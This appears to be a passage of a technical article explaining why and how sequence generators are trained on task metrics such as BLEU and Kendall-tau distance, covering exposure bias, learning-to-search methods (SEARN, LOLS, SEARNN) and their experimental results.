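# Training Sequence Generators on BLEU, Kendall-tau and Other Task Metrics Instead of Likelihood

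## Likelihood training and the metrics that outputs are scored on

Programs that translate text, caption images, summarise articles or write code mostly build their output one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. To translate a German sentence into English, for example, a neural network reads the sentence and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the translation. The program picks a token, feeds it back into the network to get probabilities for the next one, and repeats this until it picks an end marker. Such models are called autoregressive because each token depends on the tokens before it, as well as on the input.

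Developers usually train a sequence generator on pairs of inputs and human-written reference texts, by making the reference text more probable. They then evaluate the model with a score that compares its finished output with the reference. In machine translation, that score was for many years BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. For putting shuffled words back in order, it can be the Kendall-tau distance, which counts pairs of words in the wrong order. Neither score has a usable gradient, so neither can simply replace the usual training loss. Researchers have looked for ways to train on such scores since at least 2009, and began applying the idea to neural text generators around 2015.

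### The model, its loss and its decoder

Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. Maximum likelihood training (MLE) adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability for the reference text, averaged over the training set:

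L = −log p(y | x) = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

In teacher forcing, the model receives the preceding reference tokens at every position, even where it would have generated different ones. This keeps the compute needed for training low, because the reference supplies every prefix in advance and the model never has to generate anything.

At test time there is no reference, and the program has to search for an output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, when one of probability 0.36 was available. Beam search reduces such errors by keeping the k most probable partial sequences at each step. Ranzato, Chopra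 and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, say that it typically gains one or two BLEU points but takes at least k times as long as greedy decoding.

### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing gives the model no practice with its own mistakes. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the trained model, generating on its own, has produced "I took a walk". It must continue from a prefix it never saw when training on this sentence. Ranzato and colleagues called this discrepancy exposure bias and expected errors to accumulate quickly along the output. They used the same sentence to criticise an early remedy, which mixes the model's own words into the training prefixes but keeps the reference word at each position as the target. The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the loss pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk", whereas a sensible target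 would depend on the words already in the prefix.

People have argued for a decade about how much damage exposure bias does. The pessimistic estimate is that if each token is wrong with probability e, an output of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, 100 tokens have a 37% chance of being error-free. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this estimate is tight only when the errors are independent, and that they aren't independent in a transformer, which attends back over its own output.

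He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the claim directly. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue both real text and text it had sampled itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been clearly better, and more so for longer prefixes. The ratio between the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. Continuations of real text did score 6 to 10% better than continuations of text with its words shuffled, but the model recovered and wrote passable sentences even after shuffled text.

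Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using a different measurement. They used a small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) to complete 20,000 Wikipedia openings to a length of up to 512 tokens, and added up how far its next-token probabilities differed from those of an "oracle". They compared the total with what the model's error rate on human-written prefixes would predict. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than predicted, beam search 70% more, and plain sampling 39% more. Perplexity, the usual summary of likelihood on held-out text, does not capture this excess because it averages errors over human-written prefixes only.

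Arora and colleagues describe the accumulation as near-quadratic in length, which may fit the curve's shape but gives little indication of its height. For T tokens with average error ε, the theory they borrow from imitation learning allows any total between Tε, where nothing accumulates, and T²ε. At 500 tokens the maximum is 500 times the minimum, while a 61% excess is 1.6 times the minimum. The oracle is also a weak point, because it was another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and its predictions may be unreliable after a stretch of odd machine-written text.

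Both experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, but the effect has also appeared in newer ones, mostly where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the accumulated divergence between such a student and its teacher on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens, once with reference prefixes and once with the student's own. The gap between the two measurements widened with length. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports the same kind of accumulation for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. It also finds that the teacher's predictions shift when it continues text written by the student, and that this shift grows with length. The 2022 oracle might have the same problem.

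The mismatch is real, but its size depends on the decoder and on how far the model falls short of what it imitates. The mismatch alone is not a strong enough reason to give up likelihood training.

### Loss-evaluation mismatch

The other complaint about MLE is that it minimises one quantity while users judge outputs by another. Suppose two translation models both give the reference translation a probability of 0.4. Model A puts the remaining 0.6 on a version with one word changed, and model B puts it on gibberish. Their losses on this sentence are identical, −log 0.4 or about 0.92. If some metric scores the reference 100, the version with one word changed 80 and the gibberish 0, the expected score of a sampled output is 88 for model A and 40 for model B.

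Early papers described the mismatch between likelihood training and task metrics as one between a word-level loss and a sequence-level metric. Wiseman and Rush (2016) do so in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, following Ranzato and colleagues. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2017) corrected this in *SEARNN*. When each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, the product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence, so MLE is already a sequence-level loss. It would be local only if the model in effect looked back at just the last few tokens. Leblond and colleagues instead fault MLE for being close to a 0/1 loss, since it treats all outputs other than the reference alike, however close they are to it.

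The correction matters because there are theorems about sequence-level likelihood. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) first considers the case where the model class contains the true distribution of reference texts. In that case, the distribution learned by MLE approaches the true one at a rate that does not depend on sequence length. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the average score of the model's sampled outputs then falls below the references' average by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which is bounded, unlike log loss. With enough data and a rich enough model, errors therefore need not accumulate as sequences get longer.

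Real models do not contain the true distribution, so the guarantee fails. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 governs outputs of H binary tokens. In nearly all contexts the right output is a string of fair coin flips, which θ = 0 reproduces exactly. In one context out of H the right output is all ones, which θ = 0 gets wrong. Setting θ = 0 is the sensible choice because its total error is only of order 1/H, but maximizing likelihood selects θ = 1. The rare context contributes H tokens' worth of loss when it occurs, which outweighs the slight misfit that θ = 1 causes on each common token. These misfits add up across a string, and the chosen model's error is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to H.

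This happens even with infinite data and perfect optimisation. It also happens without exposure bias, because the tokens in the example do not depend on one another. Changing the result therefore requires a different objective, and training the model on its own prefixes would not help.

Training on a metric can also raise the score of even a perfect model, because the metric favors typical wording. A model that samples freely among good translations will often miss the wording of the single reference it is scored against. If it always picked the most typical wording instead, it would share more words with that reference and score higher without translating any better.

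### BLEU and the Kendall-tau distance

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It rests on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so the output "the the the the" gets 2 out of 4, and not 4 out of 4, against a reference that has "the" twice. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

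BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), with BP = min(1, exp(1 − r/h))

Here r is the length of the reference and h the length of the output. Without the penalty, a system could score well by outputting only a few high-confidence words. The penalty cuts the score of an output half as long as the reference by 63%. Researchers usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. It was designed for whole test sets, with the counts pooled over all sentences, and on a single sentence it is often zero unless the counts are smoothed.

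The Kendall-tau distance applies when the output contains exactly the tokens of the reference, perhaps in a different order. Number the tokens by their place in the reference. The distance is the share of token pairs that stand in the wrong order:

K = (number of inverted pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The normalized Kendall-tau distance K runs from 0 for the reference order to 1 for the exact reverse. The number of inverted pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that would restore the reference. Some papers instead report the coefficient τ = 1 − 2K, which runs from 1 down to −1. Saparina and Osokin (2019), in *Cost-Sensitive Training for Autoregressive Models*, used the distance for word ordering, where they could force the model to output a permutation of its input. In translation, words can be missing or different, so one has to align the output with the reference first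 and compare only the words that match.

Some evidence suggests that people care about what τ measures. In *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering* (2006), Lapata shuffled the sentences of eight short news and accident reports to different degrees, and 179 volunteers rated how comprehensible the results were. The ratings correlated moderately with τ (0.45), but this result for sentence order may not carry over to the order of words within a sentence.

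Several other metrics come up in this literature:

- METEOR aligns the words of output and reference, combines precision with recall, and takes off points for each break in the matched word order. A run of matched words without a break is a chunk.
- TER (translation edit rate) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Moving a whole phrase counts as one edit.
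- ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, is mostly about recall. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's bigrams that the output contains.
- CIDEr compares an image caption with several human captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset.
- Learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings.

### How far the metrics can disagree

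Suppose the reference is the tokens 1 to 8 in order, and we compare two wrong outputs. One swaps the two halves (5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4), and the other swaps each pair of neighbours (2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7).

With the halves swapped, all 8 single tokens match, as do 6 of the 7 bigrams, 4 of the 6 trigrams and 2 of the 5 four-grams. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is (1 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5)^(1/4), or 69 on the 0–100 scale. But tokens 5 to 8 all come before tokens 1 to 4, so 16 of the 28 pairs are inverted. With neighbours swapped, only 4 pairs are inverted, but no bigram matches, so p₂ is zero and BLEU is therefore zero.

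| | 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed (higher is better) | 69.1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | 85.7 | 0 |
| METEOR chunks (fewer is better) | 2 | 8 |
| TER (lower is better) | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Kendall-tau distance, as a percentage (lower is better) | 57.1 | 14.3 |

Only the Kendall-tau distance ranks the output with swapped neighbours higher. The other four metrics all reward intact runs of tokens in some way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

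The same problem occurs in machine translation. In *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs*, Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010) found that statistical systems translating from Japanese tended to swap clauses. For the reference "he was interested in world history because he read the book", the typical system output was "he read the book because he was interested in world history". This output reverses cause and effect but still has a BLEU score of 74. Its τ is −0.236, because 34 of the 55 word pairs are inverted. Isozaki and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer rank correlation for such language pairs.

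However, the same example also shows that the Kendall-tau distance penalizes a harmless reordering almost as heavily as a harmful one. The output "because he read the book he was interested in world history" means the same as the reference, but by the same arithmetic it gets a BLEU of 81 and has 30 inverted pairs. It beats the output that gets the meaning backwards by only 7 BLEU points and 4 pairs out of 55.

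### Why the metrics yield no gradient

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss, which measures how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. This is easy to compute for MLE because the probability of each reference token is a smooth function of the parameters. A metric such as BLEU instead scores a finished list of tokens, which the decoder chooses using the model's probabilities. If the decoder picks "long" at 51% over "short" at 49%, a small change in the parameters might shift the probabilities to 52% and 48%. The decoder still picks "long", so the BLEU score stays the same. The derivative of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the point where "short" overtakes "long" and the score jumps.

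Learned metrics have the same problem. COMET is a neural network, so one can differentiate its score with respect to the vectors that represent the words it reads. But the gradient still stops at the choice of token, because the generator can't write a word halfway between "long" and "short".

One solution is to optimize the expected score of a sampled output, ∑ p(y | x) · score(y) over all possible outputs y. This is a smooth function of the parameters because they affect only the probabilities. But the sum is too large to compute. For text generation, Ranzato and colleagues (2015) give a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which means between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ terms. Every practical method therefore uses a small selection of outputs. Some methods sample complete outputs and score those. Learning to search builds a prefix (the roll-in), tries different next tokens,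 and completes each attempt (the roll-out) to see what score it gets.

### Three steps at which a gain can be lost

Any of these methods may raise the score it optimises without benefiting anyone. The difference between the gain in that score and the intended gain is the proxy gap, which can arise at three steps.

1. From the training cost to the target metric. The training cost is the score that the program computes during training, and it is often a simplified stand-in for the metric reported on the test set. A method may train on smoothed BLEU for single sentences and report BLEU for the whole corpus. Saparina and Osokin trained on a reduced METEOR that counts only exact word matches, because the full one was too slow to compute at every step.
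2. From the target metric to other metrics. A model that moved from 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7 to 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 would gain 69 BLEU points while its inverted pairs rose from 4 to 16. Only a held-out metric, one that played no part in training, decoding or model selection, can reveal this kind of loss.
3. From metrics to human judgement. All the automatic scores may rise together and readers may still see no improvement, or see a translation that has cause and effect the wrong way round.

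## How learning to search turns a sequence score into token costs

A metric such as BLEU or the Kendall-tau distance scores a finished sequence, but an autoregressive model picks one token at a time. Learning to search (L2S) uses the sequence score to give each candidate token a cost, which is high if the token leads to a bad score. Training then becomes a series of classification problems in which the model should pick low-cost tokens.

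### The procedure on a four-token sequence

In L2S, as in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which here is a token. The learned policy is the current model, which usually takes its most probable token. The reference policy uses the reference text to choose the token that leads to the best score, or the best score it can find. A mixed policy switches between the two at random.

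For each training pair, the program goes through four steps:

1. Roll-in: it builds a prefix with one of these policies.
2. It makes one copy of the prefix for each candidate token and appends the token.
3. Roll-out: it completes every copy, possibly with a different policy from the one that built the prefix.
4. It compares each completed sequence with the reference text. The scores form a cost vector, with one entry per candidate.

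The program does this at every position, so a sequence of T tokens yields T cost vectors.

Suppose the reference is 1 2 3 4 and the model has to output these four tokens in some order. During roll-in the model has written 2, so the candidates for the next position are 1, 3 and 4. The roll-out uses the reference policy of Saparina and Osokin, which appends the missing tokens in their reference order. They proved that this completion minimizes the Kendall-tau distance. There are six pairs of tokens, so each inverted pair adds 1/6 to the cost.

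| Token tried | Completed sequence | Inverted pairs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 1 3 4 | 2–1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2 3 1 4 | 2–1, 3–1 | 2/6 |
| 4 | 2 4 1 3 | 2–1, 4–1, 4–3 | 3/6 |

No candidate has a cost of zero, because 2 already stands before 1 and no later choice can change that. Many L2S methods therefore subtract the lowest cost from every candidate's cost, which gives 0, 1/6 and 2/6. These adjusted costs measure only the error added by the choice at this position.

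Token 1 is the right target here, even though the reference has 2 in second place, because the model has already used 2. A method that feeds the model its own prefix but keeps the reference token as the target would push it towards 2 2, the same kind of repetition as in "I took a walk walk".

The costs also depend on whether the reference policy or the current model completes the sequence. Suppose the current model does, and it tends to put 4 before 3 but gets other pairs right. It produces 2 1 4 3 after token 1 and 2 3 1 4 after token 3. Both sequences cost 2/6, so tokens 1 and 3 now look equally good. A reference roll-out measures a token's cost when the rest of the sequence is completed as well as possible, whereas a learned roll-out includes the mistakes the model currently makes.

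### SEARN and the gradual hand-over

Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) introduced SEARN, the first algorithm of this family, in *Search-based Structured Prediction*. They wanted to use off-the-shelf classifiers to train on any loss, including losses that do not split into one part per token. SEARN needs only a cost-sensitive classifier, which receives a cost for every possible label during training and tries to choose labels with low costs. It uses the same classifier at every position.

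SEARN starts with the reference policy as its current policy. In each round it runs the current policy over the whole training set, collects a cost vector at every position, and trains a new classifier to completion on the result. It then blends the new classifier h′ into the current policy h:

h ← βh′ + (1 − β)h

For each token, the blended policy uses the new classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise. After k rounds, the reference policy makes only a share (1 − β)ᵏ of the choices. Once that share is small, SEARN drops the reference policy, because it needs reference text that isn't available at test time.

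The hand-over addresses a problem that people later named exposure bias. Daumé and colleagues quote a theorem by Matti Kääriäinen about a classifier that has trained only on correct prefixes and errs with probability ε on them. There are problems with two labels per position where such a classifier, working from its own predictions, gets this many of T labels wrong on average:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

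With a 1% error rate and 100 labels, the formula gives about 29 wrong labels, rather than the 1 that the error rate alone would suggest. It applies to a sequence in which each label depends only on the previous one, so an error inverts every later label until another error reverses the effect. This is a worst case, and errors accumulated much less in the experiments on language models.

SEARN comes with a bound on the loss of the final policy:

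L(final policy) ≤ L(reference policy) + 2T ℓ ln T + (1 + ln T) c / T

Here ℓ is the average cost-sensitive loss of the classifiers from all rounds, and c is the worst loss an output can have, averaged over the training distribution. Classifiers with low loss therefore produce good sequences, and the penalty for classifier errors grows only slightly faster than the length T.

The bound guarantees little in practice. It assumes β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. For sequences of 20 tokens, that means about 48,000 rounds. Even then, the bound's last term is a fifth of the worst possible loss, or 20 BLEU points. Daumé and colleagues called these settings pessimistic and used development data to choose β and the number of rounds instead.

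SEARN improved every classifier it was tested with. On a set of handwritten words, it raised the share of letters that a linear support vector machine got right from 82.4% to 90.6%. SEARN also trained a summariser on ROUGE-2, an early case of training text output on a task metric. The summariser grew sentences word by word along their parse trees. For 100-word summaries it scored 0.042, against 0.034 for the strongest earlier system trained on the same data. A search with access to the human summaries reached 0.073, so the summariser was still far below the best score available to it.

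Finding the best completion of a half-written summary under ROUGE was intractable, so they used beam search to find a good one. In the handwriting experiment and the other labelling tasks, they also simplified the cost calculation. The theory calls for roll-outs with the current blend, but they computed each label's cost as if the reference policy made all the remaining choices. They reported that this usually works better than a single random roll-out, which adds noise. However, the costs are then only as good as the reference policy.

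### When the reference policy is poor

SEARN's bound compares the final policy with the reference policy, so it has little value if the reference policy is bad. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of laying out a web page, where the only reference is the existing rule-based system. The bound then guarantees only that the learned policy will do almost as well as that system.

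Text generation has a similar problem, even though reference texts exist. A simple reference policy copies the reference token at the same position. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took long", this policy adds "long walk", producing "I took long long walk". Leblond and colleagues describe this weakness and note that skipping the repeated word would be better.

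Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), chooses the roll-in and roll-out policies separately. The learned policy always builds the prefix. For each roll-out, LOLS randomly picks one policy to complete the whole sequence, choosing the reference policy with probability β and the learned policy otherwise. SEARN instead picks a policy at every token. LOLS also updates its classifier after each training example instead of training a new one on the whole set, so it keeps only one current policy. When β is 1, LOLS is almost identical to AggreVaTe, an earlier method that always uses the reference policy for roll-outs.

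Chang and colleagues worked out what can go wrong with each combination:

| | Reference roll-out | Mixed roll-out | Learned roll-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference roll-in | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Learned roll-in | Not locally optimal | Recommended | Reinforcement learning |

"Inconsistent" means the classifier can solve every classification problem it receives perfectly and still produce output far worse than the reference policy's. A policy is locally optimal if no change to a single decision would improve its result. When the learned policy is used for both roll-in and roll-out, the reference text is used only to compute the final score. This turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder.

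Their proof of Theorem 1 uses small counterexamples with two decisions. The first decision is between a and b. After a, the options are c with a loss of 0 and d with a loss of 10. After b, they are e with a loss of 100 and f with a loss of 0. The reference policy chooses a and then c, and would choose f after b.

With a reference roll-in, the program collects cost vectors only at the start and after a. At the start it also tries b, but the reference policy then chooses f, so a and b both have zero cost. The classifier may therefore learn to choose b. It has had no training on what to do after b, and choosing between e and f with equal probability gives a loss of 100 half the time.

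If the model did the roll-outs, the costs would reflect the danger of choosing b, but a reference roll-in can still fail. In a variant of the example, the classifier's features do not distinguish a from b, so it chooses b half the time regardless of the costs. The program still never collects a cost vector after b if it uses a reference roll-in. With a learned roll-in, the prefix b comes up as soon as the model chooses it, and the next cost vector gives f a lower cost than e.

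Theorem 2 concerns reference roll-outs. Again the first decision is between a and b, but now the options afterwards are c and d in both cases. The features after a and after b are identical, so the classifier has to make the same choice in both places. The losses are:

| First decision | Then c | Then d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 − ε |
| b | 1 + ε | 0 |

The reference policy chooses a and always follows with c. Reference roll-outs therefore assign a cost of 1 to a and 1 + ε to b, so the classifier learns to choose a. After a, it learns to choose d, which has a slightly lower cost than c. Its final loss is 1 − ε, but changing its first decision to b would reduce the loss to zero. The roll-outs miss this because the reference policy always follows b with c. If the model had completed some of the sequences itself, it would have followed b with d, which would have lowered b's cost.

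### What LOLS guarantees

The main result about LOLS, Theorem 3, bounds a weighted sum of two kinds of regret. Regret is how much worse a policy does than some alternative. Write J for a policy's expected loss and π̄ for the average of all the policies that the algorithm passes through. Then:

β (J(π̄) − J(reference policy)) + (1 − β) ∑ₜ (J(π̄) − Dₜ) ≤ T δ

Dₜ is the lowest expected loss achievable by changing only the decision rule at position t and following π̄ everywhere else. The first bracket is the regret to the reference policy, and the sum is the regret to one-step deviations. On the right, δ is the average excess cost of the tokens the classifier chose during training.

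The bound gives a kind of guarantee that SEARN's did not. If the reference policy is optimal, the first bracket cannot be negative, so when δ is small the sum must be small too, and the learned policy is nearly locally optimal. If the reference policy is terrible, the first bracket can be strongly negative and the regret to one-step deviations can be large, but then the learned policy is far better than its reference.

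A locally optimal policy can still be bad if improving it requires changing two decisions together. The theorem's δ also need not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any policy. Suppose token A costs 0 when the reference policy completes the sequence and 1 when the model does, and token B costs the reverse. With β at one half, both tokens cost 0.5 on average. The definition of δ compares this average with the cost of the best token for each kind of roll-out separately, which is 0 in both cases, so the classifier falls short by 0.5 whichever token it picks.

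Reaching a local optimum can also take a very long time. Chang and colleagues considered T decisions with two options each and policies that depend only on the position, so T bits describe each policy. They constructed losses for which an algorithm that repeatedly moves to the best policy one bit away must pass through a number of policies proportional to 2ᵀ. The construction does not work for Hamming loss, which counts wrong labels, and they left open which other losses it fails for.

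Chang and colleagues' experiments support much of the analysis. The most informative one is on dependency parsing, where the program has to find each word's parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. The figures are the percentage of words with the right parent. They tried three reference policies: an optimal one, a suboptimal one that guesses when the right action isn't obvious, and a bad one that always takes an arbitrary legal action.

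| Reference policy | Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixed roll-out | Learned roll-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | Reference | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learned | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | Reference | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Suboptimal | Learned | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Reference | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learned | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When the reference policy went from optimal to arbitrary, accuracy dropped by 1.1 points with a learned roll-in and a mixed roll-out, and by 15 points with reference roll-outs. SEARN's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 63.4.

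Chang and colleagues overstate their results. They write that rolling in with the reference is always bad, but it wins one of the nine comparisons in the parsing table and made almost no difference on part-of-speech tagging (95.58% against 95.61% with reference roll-outs). They also write that LOLS clearly beats SEARN on all tasks, but SEARN scores higher on tagging, at 94.9% against 94.1%. The reference policy is optimal on that task, and replacing half of its roll-outs with the model's own lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Mixing roll-outs protects against a bad reference policy but lowers accuracy when the reference is good.

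### SEARNN and the missing gradient

SEARN and LOLS used hand-made features and mostly linear classifiers. Nguyen (2016), in *Imitation Learning with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that a recurrent network already fits the scheme, since its hidden state describes the current position in the search and choosing a token leads to the next state. Teacher forcing is then a reference roll-in. Nguyen also equated scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the prefixes, with DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm. Teacher forcing and scheduled sampling don't use the metric because they have no roll-outs.

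Leblond and colleagues added the roll-outs in SEARNN, whose final version appeared in 2018. SEARNN follows LOLS in most respects but uses the whole network as the classifier, so the classifier learns its own features. For each batch of training pairs, it computes new cost vectors, takes one gradient step and discards the costs. It completes sequences by greedy decoding, the same method it uses at test time.

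Maximum likelihood training (MLE) is a special case in which the metric is Hamming loss, the reference policy copies the reference text in both roles, and the training loss rewards only the lowest-cost token. The lowest-cost token is then always the reference token, and the prefix is always the reference prefix. Using the reference policy in both roles is one of the inconsistent combinations in the LOLS analysis.

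This method does not require a gradient from the metric. The program calls BLEU or an edit distance as an ordinary function, gets back a number for each token, and treats these numbers as constants. If sₜ(a) is the network's score for token a at position t, and cₜ(a) is the token's cost, the training loss is a smooth function of the scores with the costs as fixed coefficients, so the gradient passes only through the scores. In the example above, the Kendall-tau costs 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 cause the update to raise the score of token 1 relative to the other two.

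Holding the costs fixed is an approximation, because they also depend on the parameters, which can affect both the prefix and how the model completes each candidate. Leblond and colleagues note that the gradient is correct if each batch is treated as having its own loss, with its own constant costs, but that it omits the parameters' effect on the costs if a single loss is meant to cover all of training. They considered it an open question whether gradients could also be propagated through the roll-in and roll-out.

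With greedy decoding, the costs change only in jumps, when a token in a prefix or completion changes. An update may well cause such a jump, and the costs it used are then out of date until the program computes new ones for that sentence. If the reference policy does all the roll-outs, as in the first table, the costs for a given prefix do not depend on the model and cannot go out of date in this way.

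### Character recognition and spelling

Leblond and colleagues first tested SEARNN on two small tasks. In character recognition, the model maps a series of images of handwritten letters to an English word of up to 15 letters, and the cost is the Hamming error. In spelling correction, they cut text to 10 characters and replaced each character with a random one with a probability of 30% or 50%. The model has to restore the original, and the cost is the edit distance divided by the length of the reference.

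The experiments compared three policy combinations and two losses. One loss trains the model towards only the token with the lowest cost. The other, a KL loss, turns the whole cost vector into a target distribution. All figures are test errors in percent.

| Task | MLE | Loss | Learned roll-in, mixed roll-out | Learned roll-in, learned roll-out | Reference roll-in, learned roll-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
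| Characters | 2.8 | Cheapest token | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Characters | 2.8 | KL | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Spelling, 30% noise | 19.3 | Cheapest token | 17.7 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| Spelling, 30% noise | 19.3 | KL | 17.7 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Spelling, 50% noise | 41.9 | Cheapest token | 37.1 | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Spelling, 50% noise | 41.9 | KL | 38.1 | 37.1 | 43.2 |

The choice of roll-in makes the largest difference. On spelling, the model did slightly worse than MLE with a reference roll-in, even though it still trained on costs from the metric. With a learned roll-in, every combination beat MLE by a clear margin.

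Leblond and colleagues conclude that the LOLS recipe of a learned roll-in and a mixed roll-out is best, but in these results mixed and learned roll-outs differ by at most 1 point, and neither is consistently better. They give no spread over repeated runs. A difference of a point may mean little, since their MLE result for the noisier spelling task changed from 43.0 in the workshop version of the paper to 41.9 in the final one.

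Text chunking, a third task that appears only in the workshop version by Leblond and colleagues, gives better support for the mixed roll-out. In this task, the model groups the words of a sentence into phrases. MLE had an error of 4.2%, and a learned roll-in with a mixed roll-out and the cheapest-token loss reduced it to 3.7%. With purely learned roll-outs, the error rose to 5.6%. All the other combinations they tried also did worse than MLE, with errors of 5.1% to 5.8% for a learned roll-in and 5.3% to 6.1% for a reference roll-in. Copying the reference text is the optimal completion for this metric, so a purely learned roll-out gives up reliable information. Chang and colleagues saw a similar drop in parsing accuracy, from 90.5 to 86.9, with an optimal reference policy.

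Training on costs thus does not guarantee an improvement over MLE, and the right combination matters more on some tasks than on others. Where it works, it has one practical advantage over methods that give a whole sampled output a single reward. Each token has its own cost, and Leblond and colleagues could train their networks without first training them by MLE.

### The exception in translation

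The rule about roll-ins did not hold for translation. On a standard set of about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs, Leblond and colleagues found that a learned roll-in did poorly. They switched to a reference roll-in with a mixed roll-out, the kind of combination that Chang and colleagues call inconsistent, and gained about 2 BLEU points over MLE before adding further regularisation. Scheduled sampling, which like a learned roll-in puts the model's own tokens into the prefix, did not improve results on the same data, even with a schedule its inventors had recommended to Leblond and colleagues.

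They suggest several reasons. Nobody has an efficient way to find the completion with the highest BLEU score, so they used a heuristic reference policy. Early in training, a learned roll-in produces prefixes that have little to do with the reference translation, and a weak reference policy may give uninformative costs for them. Optimisation may also be harder when the model generates the prefixes.

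Their most general explanation is a gap in the theory. The theorems for SEARN and LOLS translate performance on the classification problems into performance on sequences, but they take the classification performance as given. The choice of roll-in determines which classification problems the model receives, and some sets are harder than others. For example, choosing the least bad word after a garbled half-sentence can be harder than choosing the next word after a correct one. A better theorem about the effects of classification errors doesn't help if a learned roll-in makes those errors much more frequent.

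This seems right as a reading of the theorems. In the LOLS bound, the difficulty is contained in δ, which includes the lowest cost that any policy in the class can achieve on the prefixes that come up. It is a conjecture as an explanation of the translation result. The obvious check would have been to measure how well the model solved the classification problems under each roll-in, which Leblond and colleagues did not report.

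Saparina and Osokin later tried a compromise, using the learned and reference policies equally often during roll-in. For word ordering they picked one of the two at random for each sequence, and for translation and code generation they picked again at every token. They chose these settings on validation data, and all three tasks improved over MLE. Their translation data was short, simple image captions, so the results don't show whether the method would help on harder text.

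### The price of the roll-outs

Trying every token at every position takes |A| × T roll-outs per sequence, where |A| is the vocabulary size and T is the sequence length. Spelling correction, with 43 characters and 10 positions, needs 430 roll-outs per sequence. The German–English task, with 22,822 English words, needs over 456,000 for a 20-word sentence and roughly 70 billion for one pass through the training set. Doubling the sequence length quadruples the work, because it doubles both the number of roll-outs and their length. Roll-outs need only forward passes, which eases the load slightly because these run in parallel and use less memory than training steps.

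Leblond and colleagues therefore tried only some of the tokens. On the two small tasks, they took 5 per position and always included the reference token. They compared four ways of choosing tokens: uniformly at random, at random according to the model's probabilities, the same with a boost for unlikely tokens, and taking the most probable ones. They also changed the loss so that each update compares only the sampled tokens and doesn't change the scores of the rest. Otherwise, updates would lower the scores of untried tokens.

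The table gives the range of test errors over the four ways of choosing, all with a learned roll-in and a mixed roll-out.

| Task | MLE | Cheapest token, all tokens | Cheapest token, 5 tokens | KL, all tokens | KL, 5 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5–1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Spelling, 30% noise | 19.3 | 17.7 | 17.6–17.7 | 17.7 | 17.7–18.4 |
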